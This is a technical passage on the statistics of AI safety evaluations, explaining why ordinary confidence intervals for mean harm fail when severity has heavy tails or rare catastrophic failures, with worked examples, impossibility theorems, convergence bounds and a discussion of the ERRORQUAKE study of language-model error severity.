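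A similar condition applies when evaluators score several kinds of harm at once, such as financial loss and physical injury. The standard joint confidence region for the means uses Hotelling's T², a multivariate version of the squared t-statistic. In November 2026, Wang and Wang proved in *Hotelling's T^2 and the Generalized Domain of Attraction of the Normal Law* that T² has its usual chi-square limit exactly when the scores satisfy a multivariate version of that condition.

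### The limits for alpha below 2

For a tail index α between 1 and 2, the t-statistic can still have a limiting distribution, but it isn't the bell curve. *Limit Distributions of Self-Normalized Sums* (Logan, Mallows and colleagues, 1973) gives computable formulas for this limit when scores have power-law tails on both sides. The limit depends on α and on the ratio of the right tail to the left. Its density is always symmetric about zero between −1 and 1, but is symmetric over the whole line only if the two tails are equally heavy.

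Logan and colleagues also conjectured that there are no other nontrivial limits. *Limit distributions of Studentized means* (Chistyakov and Götze, 2004) confirmed this, taking "nontrivial" to mean not confined to the points −1 and 1. For such a limit to exist, the scores must be in the domain of attraction of a stable law, one of the family of distributions that sums can approach after rescaling. The normal distribution is the stable law with α = 2. For α below 2, the scores must have a regular power-law tail, which can be on one side only, so the result covers harm.

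*Weak convergence of self-normalized partial sums processes* (Csörgő and Hu, 2011) describes the limit as a ratio of two quantities, one for the total error and the other for the square function, both of which stay random as n grows. The paper also gives the limit of the largest score's share of V, which is zero in the normal case but random for α below 2. In the Pareto example, the largest score accounts for about 40% of V² on average, no matter how many interactions the evaluators test.

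Evaluators could in principle replace 1.96 with a multiplier from the correct limit, but they would need to know α to choose it. Bootstrapping the t-statistic doesn't avoid the problem. Mason and Shao (2001) found in *Bootstrapping the Student t-Statistic* that the bootstrapped statistic needs roughly the same condition for a normal limit.

### Symmetric tails

The interval can be wide enough even when the limit is not normal. If the scores are symmetric about their mean, we can treat the signs of their deviations from the mean as random and the sizes as fixed, as in the proof of the Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund inequality. Khintchine's inequality then bounds every moment of T/V, for any tail index.

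For symmetric scores, the extra terms in the formula for the fourth moment of T/V are zero, so the fourth moment is at most 3. By Markov's inequality, the chance that T/V is beyond 1.96 in either direction is then at most 3/1.96⁴, or about 20%. This bound holds even if the scores have no finite moments, in which case it applies to the interval's coverage of the centre of symmetry.

Actual coverage is usually much better than 80%. Four equally large, dominant scores can cause a miss only if they all have the same sign, which happens one time in eight, and fewer than four cannot cause one. For regular power-law tails, E[Q] approaches 1 − α/2, so the fourth moment of T/V approaches 1 + α. At α = 1.5 this limit is 2.5, compared with 3 for a normal variable. Extreme values of the t-statistic are then less common than under a normal distribution, and the usual interval tends to be slightly too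 wide.

In AI evaluation, the differences between two models' scores have this symmetry, centered on zero, if the models have the same severity distribution and evaluators test both on the same requests. An interval for the difference will then rarely exclude zero by mistake, even if the variance is infinite. The same isn't assured when one model is more dangerous than the other, because the differences are then generally asymmetric.

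### One-sided harm

When extreme scores occur only on the high side, unusually severe harms in the sample make the average too high but also widen the interval. If the sample is missing severe harms, the average is too low and the interval does not widen to compensate.

In the Pareto family, about 37% of evaluations contain no harm above the typical largest draw. Each interaction has a 1/n chance of exceeding that level, so the chance that all n stay below it is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. The table describes evaluations with no harm above that level, for n = 10,000 and a minimum severity of 1.

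| Tail index | True mean harm | Expected sample average | Typical standard error | Shortfall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.25 | 2.21 | 0.033 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.86 | 0.073 | 1.9 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 4.71 | 0.26 | 5.0 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 6.24 | 0.47 | 10.0 |

At α = 1.5, the average is typically 1.9 standard errors too low, so the top of the 95% interval is almost exactly at mean harm. About half of these intervals fall entirely below the mean. These misses make up about 18% of all evaluations, compared with 2.5% for a valid 95% interval. Coverage therefore cannot be much above 80%, even if all the other intervals contain the mean.

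At α = 1.1, a typical interval in this group runs from 5.3 to 7.2, while the true mean harm is 11. Almost all intervals in the group miss the true mean, so coverage is at most about 63%.

More data do not solve this, because the shortfall and the standard error shrink at the same rate. Their ratio approaches √(α(2 − α))/(α − 1). At α = 1.5, it is 1.9 with 10,000 interactions and 1.77 with a million, and its limit is 1.73. The intervals therefore get narrower while their coverage stays well below 95%. The limiting ratio falls to zero as α approaches 2, which is consistent with the normal limit there.

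Irregular tails can be worse. Giné and colleagues construct a score that takes the values 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. The probability of each value is proportional to the value raised to the power −α, with α between 1 and 2. Otherwise, the score takes a fixed negative value that makes the mean zero. Adding a constant turns the score into a severity whose minimum is zero, without affecting the t-statistic.

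If α = 1.5 and the constant of proportionality is 1, an evaluation with about 16.8 million interactions contains one harm at the 65,536 level on average, but 37% of such evaluations contain none. In those, T/V averages about −3. At about 280 trillion interactions, the sample size that matches the next level, the corresponding average is about −15. So T/V has no limiting distribution, and no fixed multiplier would be large enough at every sample size. If the same scores had random signs, T/V would stay bounded.

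Jing, Shao and Zhou (2004) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Saddlepoint Approximation for Student's t-Statistic with No Moment Conditions*. They derive an accurate approximation for the tail probabilities of the t-statistic that requires no finite moments, and conclude that it confirms the "folklore" that the t-statistic is robust against outliers. But their theorem concerns values of T/V that are a fixed fraction of √n, its largest possible value. With 1,000 interactions, 1.96 is only 6% of that maximum, and they note that the middle of the distribution needs stronger conditions than the tails. Their approximation also depends on the distribution of the scores, which evaluators do not know.

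Published coverage figures for α below 2 are scarce. The closest simulation is in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007), which studies the ratio of two means. It uses Pareto scores with tail indices from 1.1 to 2.5, rescaled to have a mean of 1, and repeats each simulation 1,000 times. Some runs flip one distribution so that its heavy tail points downwards, which allows a test of the effect of direction. But the coverage results are for ratios and can't be converted into coverage figures for the error bar on a single mean.

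### When mean harm is infinite

If α is below 1, there is no finite mean for the interval to contain. The sample average converges to a constant if and only if the mean is finite, by Kolmogorov's law of large numbers (which Korchevsky also states). For a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and α = 0.8, a typical average is around 36 with 10,000 interactions and around 122 with a million, so evaluators who tested the same system for longer would typically report higher average harm.

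At α = 1, the mean of a pure power law is also infinite, but the sample average grows only like log n. A tail that falls slightly faster than 1/h can have a finite mean. Even with a finite mean, the t-statistic can be unbounded when one tail is heavier than the other, as an example from Giné and colleagues shows. Harm also has one tail heavier than the other.

For α below 1, the error bar from a large enough sample is about as likely to contain one fixed value as another, such as 3 or 300. Subtracting a fixed number from every severity changes the total by an amount proportional to n, but the total itself grows faster, like n^(1/α). The t-statistic therefore has the same limiting distribution whether it is measured from 3 or from 300.

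The most extreme tails fall more slowly than any power of h. Chistyakov and Götze show that for these tails T/V can only be −1 or 1 in the limit. For harm it approaches 1, because a single interaction accounts for nearly all of the total. The standard error is then about equal to the average, so the interval runs from about −0.96 to 2.96 times the average. Since the average grows without limit, the chance that this interval contains any fixed number approaches 100%.

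## When the variance is finite but severe failures are too rare to appear

If the variance of severity is finite, the error bar becomes valid once the sample is large enough, but that can take far more samples than any evaluation has. In smaller samples, the sample variance may be far below the true variance, and the sample average may be far from normally distributed. Both happen when most of the mean harm comes from failures so rare that a typical evaluation contains none.

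### A one-in-a-million failure

Suppose an agent causes harm of 1 with probability 0.01, causes harm of 1,000,000 with probability one in a million, and is otherwise harmless. The minor failures contribute 0.01 to mean harm and the severe ones contribute 1, so mean harm is 1.01. Severity never exceeds 1,000,000, so every moment is finite. The standard deviation σ is about 1,000.

Evaluators test 10,000 interactions. The chance that they see no severe failure is 0.999999 to the power 10,000, or 99.0%. Their data then consist of about 100 ones and 9,900 zeros, which gives

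H̄ ≈ 0.010

S ≈ 0.0995

SE ≈ 0.0010

95% interval ≈ 0.010 ± 0.002

Mean harm is 1.01, about 1,000 standard errors above this average. No sample of 10,000 zeros and ones gives an interval that reaches 1.01, so the interval from every one of these evaluations excludes mean harm.

If one severe failure appears, the average and the standard error both jump to about 100, as they did in the Pareto example when the sample included a harm of one million. The interval then runs from −96 to 296, which contains the mean harm of 1.01. As in that example, the whole interval lies above mean harm only if the sample includes at least four such harms, and the chance of that is about 4 in 10 billion.

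The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the mean harm in only about 1% of evaluations, and in those the sample average is at least about 100 times too high. The sample average is still unbiased, since it is about 0.01 in 99% of evaluations and about 100 in most of the rest.

The interval fails mostly because the variance is estimated. S is typically 0.0995, about 10,000 times too small. If the evaluators knew that σ was 1,000, they would use a standard error of 10 and report H̄ ± 19.6, which contains mean harm in 99% of evaluations. The average would still be far from normally distributed, but that would not reduce coverage here.

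More data help, but only once severe failures start to appear.

| Interactions | Severe failures expected | Coverage | Intervals entirely below mean harm | Intervals entirely above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 99.0% | under 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 90.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63.2% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 10 million | 10 | 92.6% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| 100 million | 100 | 94.5% | 3.7% | 1.8% |

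Even with 100 million interactions, an interval that misses is about twice as likely to be too low as too high. Coverage also doesn't rise smoothly between the rows. It falls from about 94% at 2.9 million interactions to about 80% at 3 million, because 15% of evaluations of that size contain exactly one severe failure, and at 3 million the interval from such an evaluation ends just below mean harm. So good coverage in a simulation at one sample size doesn't guarantee good coverage at a slightly larger one.

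A second agent has the same minor failures but never fails severely. Its mean harm is 0.01, and the interval 0.010 ± 0.002 is a good one. In 99% of evaluations, the first agent produces the same kind of data as the second. Any formula that uses only the scores must treat the two agents alike in those evaluations, although the first agent's mean harm is about 100 times the second's.

### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

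This difficulty affects every method of computing an interval from the scores. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no informative interval for a mean can be valid for every distribution in a broad family. The theorem makes three assumptions about the family, which Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, sets out:

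1. Every distribution in the family has a finite mean.
2. Every real number is the mean of some distribution in the family.
3. The family is convex, meaning that a mixture of any two members is also a member. If it contains the severity distributions of two agents, it also contains that of a service that assigns each request to one of the two at random.

The family of all distributions with finite variance meets these conditions, and so does the much smaller family in which every moment is finite. This is why Müller (2020) says in *A More Robust t-Test* that the impossibility holds "even if all moments are assumed to exist".

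Suppose an interval contains the true mean at least 95% of the time for every distribution in the family. The theorem implies that it also contains each other number at least 95% of the time, whichever distribution produced the data, so its average length is infinite. If an interval is certain to have a finite lower end for even one distribution in the family, its worst coverage over the family is zero. The variance-based error bar always has finite ends, so its worst coverage is zero at every sample size.

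This is compatible with the central limit theorem, which describes what happens as n grows for a fixed distribution, because Bahadur and Savage fix n and let the distribution vary. However large n is, coverage will be about 1% for an agent whose severe failures have probability 0.01/n and dominate its mean harm.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook on statistical methods that make few assumptions, has a short proof for scores that are unbounded in both directions:

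1. Take any distribution P with mean μ, and any number y above μ.
2. Move a tiny probability ε from P to a single huge value, chosen so that the new distribution P′ has mean y. The smaller ε is, the larger this value has to be.
3. The interval is valid for P′, so it contains y in at least 95% of samples from P′.
4. A sample of n scores from P′ includes the huge value with probability at most nε, and otherwise looks like a sample from P. The interval therefore contains y in at least 95% − nε of samples from P.
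5. Since ε can be as small as we like, the interval contains y in at least 95% of samples from P.

A huge negative value does the same for numbers below μ.

The two agents above are an example of this argument, with P as the agent without severe failures, y = 1.01, ε = one in a million, and nε = 0.01. An interval that is valid for both agents must contain 1.01 in at least 94% of evaluations of the safer one, but 0.010 ± 0.002 never does. If a severe failure did harm of a billion instead of a million, mean harm would be about 1,000 and the typical data would be the same, so the interval would have to reach 1,000. The blog post *You can't estimate the mean* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which moving 0.001% of the probability from 0 to 10^85 raises the mean from 0 to 10^80, yet a sample of 1,000 will probably still be all zeros.

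Harm is never negative, so it doesn't strictly meet the second condition. But steps 1 to 5 need only huge positive values, and according to Chen's notes on this case, non-negative scores allow no useful upper limit on the mean without other restrictions. An interval valid for every severity distribution must have no upper limit in at least 95% of evaluations.

Evaluators can set a lower limit on mean harm however heavy the tail is. If harm scores are non-negative, Markov's inequality implies that the sample average H̄ is at least 20 times mean harm in no more than 5% of evaluations, so H̄/20 is a valid 95% lower limit. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests that also assume only non-negative scores and allow an infinite variance. Without assumptions about the tail, evaluators can therefore show that an agent is dangerous but not that it is safe.

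The theorem also covers sequential testing, in which evaluators decide after each interaction whether to continue, so choosing a different stopping rule doesn't help. A corollary in Chen's account says that, whatever estimator the evaluators use, they can't compute from the sample an upper limit on its expected squared error that is reliable for every distribution in the family. The same reasoning applies to the variance. A known upper limit on σ would allow a valid interval in the example, but the evaluators can't get one from their scores alone.

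### Assumptions that escape the theorem

An informative interval needs an assumption that excludes harms that are both huge and very rare. The simplest is a known ceiling on severity, which breaks the second condition because no mean can exceed the ceiling. For scores between a and b, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives an interval based on Hoeffding's inequality that is valid at every sample size. At the 95% level it is

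H̄ ± (b − a) × √(log(40) / (2n))

With a ceiling of 1,000,000 and 10,000 interactions, this interval is H̄ ± 13,600, which is valid but far too wide to be useful when mean harm is 1.01. If σ is known to be at most 1,000, Chebyshev's inequality gives a much narrower interval, H̄ ± 45, without relying on the normal distribution.

*When and How to Pilot* (2026), a paper on designing two-stage experiments, points out that knowing the variance is finite isn't enough. A known upper limit on the kurtosis is enough. *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2012) explains that such a limit breaks the third condition, because mixing two distributions that meet the limit can produce one that doesn't. If the second component is very far from the first and has a small weight ε, the kurtosis of the mixture is about 1/ε.

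Relying on a kurtosis limit can require a large sample. When every outcome in a pilot study is the same, the method in *When and How to Pilot* gives no finite upper limit on the variance unless the sample size is at least (ψ + 3) × log(1/0.05)/4, where ψ is the assumed limit on kurtosis and 5% is the allowed error. The one-in-a-million agent has a kurtosis of about a million, which makes this threshold about 749,000 interactions. In large samples, however, an interval based on the kurtosis assumption loses little precision. According to *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026), Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch have constructed an interval that is valid at finite sample sizes under a known kurtosis limit and whose ends match, to a first approximation, those of the normal interval that uses the true σ.

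Other assumptions limit how rare severe failures can be or what shape the tail can have. *You can't estimate the mean* suggests assuming that no component of the distribution has a probability below some minimum. If every type of severe failure happened at least once in 3,000 interactions, an evaluation with 10,000 interactions would miss a given type at most about 4% of the time. Müller assumes that the extreme tail is close to a generalized Pareto distribution, so the largest observed scores help estimate how likely larger ones are. That can't help when the sample contains no severe failures, which happens in 99% of evaluations of the one-in-a-million agent.

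The blog post also suggests estimating the median severity. The theorem does not apply to the median, but the median does not measure average harm, and it is zero for both agents in the example.

### The Berry–Esseen bound

If evaluators are willing to assume something about moments, they can put a number on the error of the normal approximation. The Berry–Esseen theorem applies to the sample average when σ is known. Let Z be the error of the average divided by σ/√n, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Then for every z,

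|P(Z ≤ z) − Φ(z)| ≤ C × β/√n

β = E|H − μ|³ / σ³

The theorem needs independent scores with the same distribution and a finite third moment. C is a universal constant. He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, use 0.4690, which works for every n. Esseen showed that no constant below about 0.4097 can work. He and Cheng prove that 0.4097 itself is enough once n passes a universal threshold, but the threshold they give has more than 10^16 digits. Practical improvements are small. Shevtsova (2011), in *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen type inequalities*, replaces C × β with 0.3328 × (β + 0.429), which is up to 29% smaller than He and Cheng's version when β is large.

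For the one-in-a-million agent, β is about 1,000. With 10,000 interactions, the bound is 4.7, or 3.3 in Shevtsova's form. Both bounds are uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The real error is also large, at about 0.53, because the average is about 0.1 true standard errors below mean harm in 99% of evaluations, whereas a normal variable is that low or lower only 46% of the time.

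When rare severe failures dominate the variance, β is about 1/√q, where q is their probability. The bound is then about 0.47/√(nq), so it depends only on nq, the expected number of severe failures in the sample. It is 0.15 with ten expected severe failures and 0.05 with 88. An interval has two ends, so its coverage error can be up to twice this bound.

### The Bentkus–Götze bound for the t-statistic

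Berry–Esseen leaves out the main problem in the example, because it assumes that evaluators know σ. In 1996, Vidmantas Bentkus and Friedrich Götze proved a similar bound for the t-statistic, which uses S. Let W be a centred score divided by σ. In the form that Müller gives, for some universal constant C,

|P(t ≤ z) − Φ(z)| ≤ C × E[W²; |W| > √n] + C × E[|W|³; |W| ≤ √n] / √n

The first term is the share of the variance that comes from scores more than σ√n away from the mean. The second is the Berry–Esseen quantity, computed only from the other scores. Both terms shrink to zero as n grows if the variance is finite, so the bound doesn't need a finite third moment. It covers tail indices between 2 and 3, where β is infinite and Berry–Esseen doesn't apply.

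In the example, σ√n is 100,000 with 10,000 interactions. A severe failure is ten times that size, so the first term is essentially C and gives no assurance. Above a million interactions, the number at which evaluators expect one severe failure, a severe failure is smaller than σ√n and moves into the second term, which is then about C/√(nq).

Explicit constants for the t-statistic are much larger than those for the average. Pinelis (2011), in *On the Berry–Esseen bound for the Student statistic*, reports a version by Shao with constants of 10.2 and 25, in which the cut-off between the two terms is σ√n/2 instead of σ√n. These bounds are for the self-normalized sum, which converts directly into t. In the example, Shao's bound doesn't fall below 1 until about 625 million interactions, although actual coverage is already 92.6% at 10 million. A bound above 1 is uninformative, so it doesn't show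 that an error bar is bad.

Pinelis derives a bound with smaller constants that requires higher moments, and compares it with Shao's for scores that take only two values. His bound is better unless one value is more than about 220,000 times as far from the mean as the other and the sample exceeds about 880,000. The one-in-a-million agent is almost a two-value case, with a ratio of about a million. Shao's bound is better there in large samples, since Pinelis's falls below 1 only with nearly a billion interactions. Pinelis's smaller constants help a lot when scores are less extreme. With 10,000 draws from a symmetric, fairly light-tailed distribution (Student's t with 20 degrees of freedom), his bound is 0.068, compared with 0.417 for Shao's. His results for Pareto scores are much worse, and he concludes that the t-statistic "may not be appropriate" when scores are significantly skewed.

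### How often the ordinary t-test fails in simulations

Because the general bounds are so loose, simulations give a better idea of how the error bar performs at realistic sample sizes. Müller simulated the ordinary t-test of whether the mean equals its true value. A test at the 5% level rejects the true mean exactly when the 95% interval misses it, so if the interval is valid, the test rejects the true mean 5% of the time. The test takes its multiplier from Student's t distribution (2.01 for 50 observations), so the interval is slightly wider than one based on 1.96. Müller ran each simulation 20,000 times and rescaled every distribution to have mean zero and variance one.

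| Distribution of scores | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom (symmetric) | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Lognormal | 10.0% | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| Pareto, xi = 0.4 | 13.6% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| 95% narrow normal, 5% lognormal | 18.8% | 15.4% | 9.6% |

The Pareto scores have a tail index of 2.5, so their variance is finite and their third moment is infinite. The test falsely rejects the true mean 13.6% of the time with 50 observations and 7.9% of the time with 500. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom also has an infinite third moment, but the test's false rejection rate for it never exceeds 5%. Müller attributes this to symmetry and cites a result by Bakirov and Székely that the 5% t-test stays valid, even in small samples, for a broad class of symmetric distributions that includes every Student's t. Severity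 has extreme values on one side only, so the Pareto row is more relevant.

Müller also explains why the normal approximation improves slowly for a one-sided Pareto tail. A score larger than σ√n is large enough to disturb the approximation, and the chance that a sample contains one falls only like n^(1 − α/2), where α is the tail index. When α is 2.5, this is n^(−1/4). The largest error in the distribution of the t-statistic cannot shrink faster than that, so halving it takes at least 16 times as much data. In the simulations, the excess in the false rejection rate fell somewhat faster, from 8.6 percentage points with 50 observations to 2.9 with 500, because it depends on the distribution near ±2 and not on the point where the error is largest.

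The highest rates in the table come from a distribution whose moments are all finite, so the rarity of severe failures evidently matters more here than the tail index. The distribution draws 95% of scores from a narrow normal distribution and 5% from a much wider lognormal one. With 50 observations, a sample contains 2.5 lognormal draws on average, and 8% of samples contain none.

The total number of interactions can therefore be a misleading measure of sample size. Müller describes a sample of 5,000 in which 99% of the distribution is exactly zero and the rest follows a Pareto distribution shifted to have mean zero. Only about 50 scores are nonzero, so the tail causes as much trouble as it would in a sample of 50. Agent evaluations in which 1% of interactions cause harm have a similar structure.

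### Small evaluations of accuracy

Pass/fail scores avoid the worst of these problems because they have a ceiling of 1, but the error bar can still fail when the sample is small. Bowyer and colleagues found 92.5% coverage in simulations with 100 questions, and also tested samples of 3, 10 and 30, for a total of 80,000 artificial datasets. They repeated the experiment five times, which put the standard error of each coverage figure at around 0.1 percentage points or less, too small to explain the 2.5-point shortfall from the 95% target. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of that target.

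One cause is a milder form of the problem in the one-in-a-million example. If a model gets every question right, the sample variance is zero, so the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues show this on a real 20-question benchmark of tool use. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. Both had close to the stated coverage in small samples. After 100 passes and no failures, the usual 95% interval for the failure rate is exactly 0, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%.

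Bowyer and colleagues accept that the standard formula works well enough when an evaluation has thousands of questions, and they "do not disagree" that methods based on the central limit theorem usually suffice when their assumptions hold. But they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples. They also reject a fixed sample size above which the theorem is safe to use, because the size needed depends on the context.

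The reply is right for ordinary accuracy scores. When a model passes half the questions, β is 1, its lowest possible value, and the Berry–Esseen bound falls to 0.05 with 88 questions. For the one-in-a-million agent, the bound takes 88 million interactions to fall to 0.05.

It can be harder to put error bars on safety tests, even with pass/fail scores, because failure rates are often close to zero. Bowyer and colleagues drew true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100%, so only about one in 50 was within a percentage point of either end. If the true failure rate is 1%, 37% of evaluations with 100 questions contain no failures, and the usual interval covers the true rate about 63% of the time. Using thousands of questions fixes this at a failure rate of 1%, but at a rate of one in 10,000, an evaluation with 5,000 questions still has a 61% chance of containing no failures.

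## Severity scores with a ceiling and harm without one

Most safety metrics have a low maximum score, which limits how much extreme harms can distort their error bars. A pass/fail result is 0 or 1, and a rating from 1 to 5 stops at 5 however bad the outcome. The variance of such a score is always finite, so its error bar can be valid. But mean harm is a different quantity from the mean score, and its error bar may be much less reliable.

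### Metrics that cannot have heavy tails

*Bounded Statistics* (2018) proves that a score with a lower and an upper limit has finite moments of every order. If the score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, no positive power of it can exceed 1, so neither can the expected value of that power. The variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, so a rating from 1 to 5 has a variance of at most 4. Scores from safety classifiers that output a number between 0 and 1 have the same kind of ceiling, which matters for attempts to fit tails to them.

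A ceiling on severity scores makes the problem of rare failures manageable. A small sample may still contain none of them, as with pass/fail scores. But if an agent gets a 5 in one interaction in 1,000 and a 1 in all the others, evaluators with 100,000 interactions can expect about a hundred 5s, and the error bar on the mean rating is close to valid.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 use the designers' own judgement or labels from a language model, or give no reason. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as "indicative trends" rather than precise measurements.

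Mean harm is the probability of failure multiplied by the expected severity of a failure. A pass/fail rate measures only the probability, so severity, including any heavy tail, has to be estimated from other data. Yu and colleagues start from a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo produced copyright-infringing material in 0.6% of attempts to extract it, and estimate that a medium-sized platform would face a liability of roughly $10,000 a year. They multiply the failure rate by the number of queries, the share that are adversarial, the share of infringements that lead to legal action, and damages of about $31,600 per case.

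They present this as an order-of-magnitude illustration, and the result depends heavily on the tail of the damages distribution. The damages figure of $31,600 is an average on a logarithmic scale, and damages two standard deviations above it are about $2.9 million. If damages are lognormal, the ordinary mean is about 13 times $31,600. Using that mean would also make expected liability about 13 times higher, without changing the failure rate or its error bar.

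### From points to harm

Graded scores contain some information about severity, but evaluators still need to know how much worse a 4 is than a 3. Suppose one agent scores 1 in 4% of interactions and another scores 4 in 1% of them, and both score 0 the rest of the time. Both have a mean score of 0.04. If a score of 1 means harm of 1 and each further point multiplies harm by ten, mean harm is 0.04 for the first agent and 10 for the second. Both agents can have valid error bars around their mean scores, even though the second does 250 times as much harm on average.

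Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers state whether their severity levels are equal steps, follow a power law or mark catastrophic thresholds. With equal steps, harm is proportional to the score and has the same kind of tail, but if each step multiplies harm, the tail can be very different.

Seismologists have worked with this distinction for a long time. In the Gutenberg–Richter law, the chance that an earthquake has magnitude M of at least m falls like 10^(−bm), so with b = 1 each extra point of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. Suppose severity scores follow the same law, and each point multiplies harm by 10^c. Then, for some constant h₀,

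H = h₀ × 10^(cM)

P(H > h) = P(M > log₁₀(h/h₀) / c), which falls like h^(−b/c)

Harm therefore has a tail index of b/c. We can get the same answer from the bands used earlier. Each additional point on the severity score makes interactions 10^b times rarer and 10^c times more harmful, so each band's contribution to the moment of order p changes by a factor of 10^(pc − b) from one band to the next. Mean harm is finite if b > c, and the variance is finite if b > 2c.

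The scores have finite moments of every order, even if the scale has no ceiling, because their tail is exponential. Corral and Serra (2019), in *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution*, point out that earthquake magnitude has a finite mean and standard deviation, but seismic moment, the physical measure of an earthquake's size, has an infinite mean under the same law because its tail index is about 0.6 or 0.7. Sornette, Knopoff and colleagues, in *Rank-Ordering Statistics of Extreme Events*, give the corresponding exponent for energy as b divided by a constant that seismologists usually take to be 1.5, so the exponent is 0.67 when b = 1.

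Whether an AI system's failures have a heavy tail depends on the unit used to measure harm, because the same failures can have a light tail in severity points and a heavy one in dollars.

There is no agreed value of c for AI harm, but scales in other fields give some idea of the range. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rates nuclear events at seven levels and says each is about ten times as severe as the one below, so c = 1. For road accidents, FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the US regulator of trucks and buses, values the mildest level of injury at 0.003 of a life and the sixth and highest at 1. Harm therefore grows by an average factor of 3.2 per level, or c = 0.5, but the steps are uneven. The first multiplies harm by about 16, and the others by 1.7 to 2.5. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues used experts' judgements to weight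 the top three of four severity levels at 0.1, 0.4 and 1, which also gives an average c of 0.5.

These scales have ceilings too. A nuclear accident ten times worse than a typical level 7 would still be rated 7, and the injury scale stops at one death, although a crash can kill many people. Scores can therefore include every extreme event without recording how extreme each one was.

### ERRORQUAKE

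In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) applied the Gutenberg–Richter law to language models. Wang put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and had other language models score the answers from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A score of 0.5 is a trivial imprecision, 2 is a clear error such as the wrong year for a major event, and 4 is a large fabrication such as an invented court case. Wang then estimated b for each model. A small b means errors become rarer only slowly as severity rises.

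The main finding is that models with similar error rates can have quite different values of b. In the paper's leading example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of questions but had slopes of 0.655 and 1.122. The table converts these slopes into tail indices for harm.

| Harm multiplier per point | c | Tail index at b = 0.655 | Tail index at b = 1.122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.25 | 2.62 | 4.49 |
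| 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.31 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.66 | 1.12 |

At c = 0.5, the variance of harm would be infinite for DeepSeek and finite for Ministral, even though their error rates are identical. At c = 1, DeepSeek's mean harm would also be infinite. At c = 0.25, both variances would be finite.

These indices are only an illustration, because they extend the scale past its maximum score of 4. Wang says that on a scale like this "asymptotic heavy-tail claims are not available", and uses "heavy-tailed" only to mean that scores fall off more slowly than an exponential. If harm did stop at a score of 4, the worst error at c = 0.5 would do 56 times as much harm as the mildest, and the usual error bar would work well in a sample of 10,000.

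The two models are also not a very good example of different tails. To estimate b, Wang's method picks a cut-off for each model and ignores the errors below it. In a refit on all 10,000 questions, it used all 5,548 of DeepSeek's errors, but only the 231 of Ministral's 5,700 errors that scored at least 2.5. The slopes also changed, to 0.595 for DeepSeek and 0.991 for Ministral. At c = 0.5 the tail indices become 1.19 and 1.98. Both are below 2, so both models would now have infinite variance, though Ministral's confidence interval extends above 2.

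The original slopes come from a run of about 4,000 questions. Wang's published rates for that run imply that each model made 17 errors with a score of 3 or more, and that none of them scored a 4. A slope of 0.655 across all of DeepSeek's errors would predict about 54 at 3 or above, so it fits the many small errors much better than the severe ones. Using the same rates but only errors scoring 2.5 or more, we estimate slopes of 0.93 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral. These estimates are based on 44 and 73 errors, with standard errors of about 0.14 and 0.13, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

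The choice of cut-off can reverse a trend. Among the 14 models with a conventional "dense" design, larger models had smaller slopes, and so heavier tails, when the method set the cut-offs (a correlation of −0.56). With a fixed cut-off of 1.5, the correlation was +0.84, so larger models had lighter tails. Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small slips, but a greater share of their remaining errors are serious fabrications. Reporting how often errors reach each severity band, an option discussed later, doesn't require choosing a cut-off or c.

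The shape of the distribution is uncertain too. Of the five families Wang tried, a stretched exponential fitted best for 13 of the 21 models, a truncated power law for four and an exponential for four. A pure power law never fitted best. The formula b/c requires scores to be exponentially distributed, so it strictly applies only to the last four models, which include neither DeepSeek nor Ministral.

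A stretched exponential can fall more slowly or more quickly than an ordinary one. If it falls more slowly and we extend it beyond the ceiling, mean harm is infinite for every positive c. If it falls more quickly, harm has finite moments of every order, like a lognormal. We can't tell from eight possible error scores between 0.5 and 4 which case would apply above 4.

The scores are also noisy. Agreement between the judges, measured by an intraclass correlation on which 1 is perfect, was 0.37 for single scores and 0.55 for the average of two, which Wang calls "fair–moderate". Three human experts agreed more closely on a sample of 519 answers, with a correlation of 0.85 for their average. In a separate audit of 340 answers that judges had scored 2, a human rater thought a third deserved 0 or 0.5.

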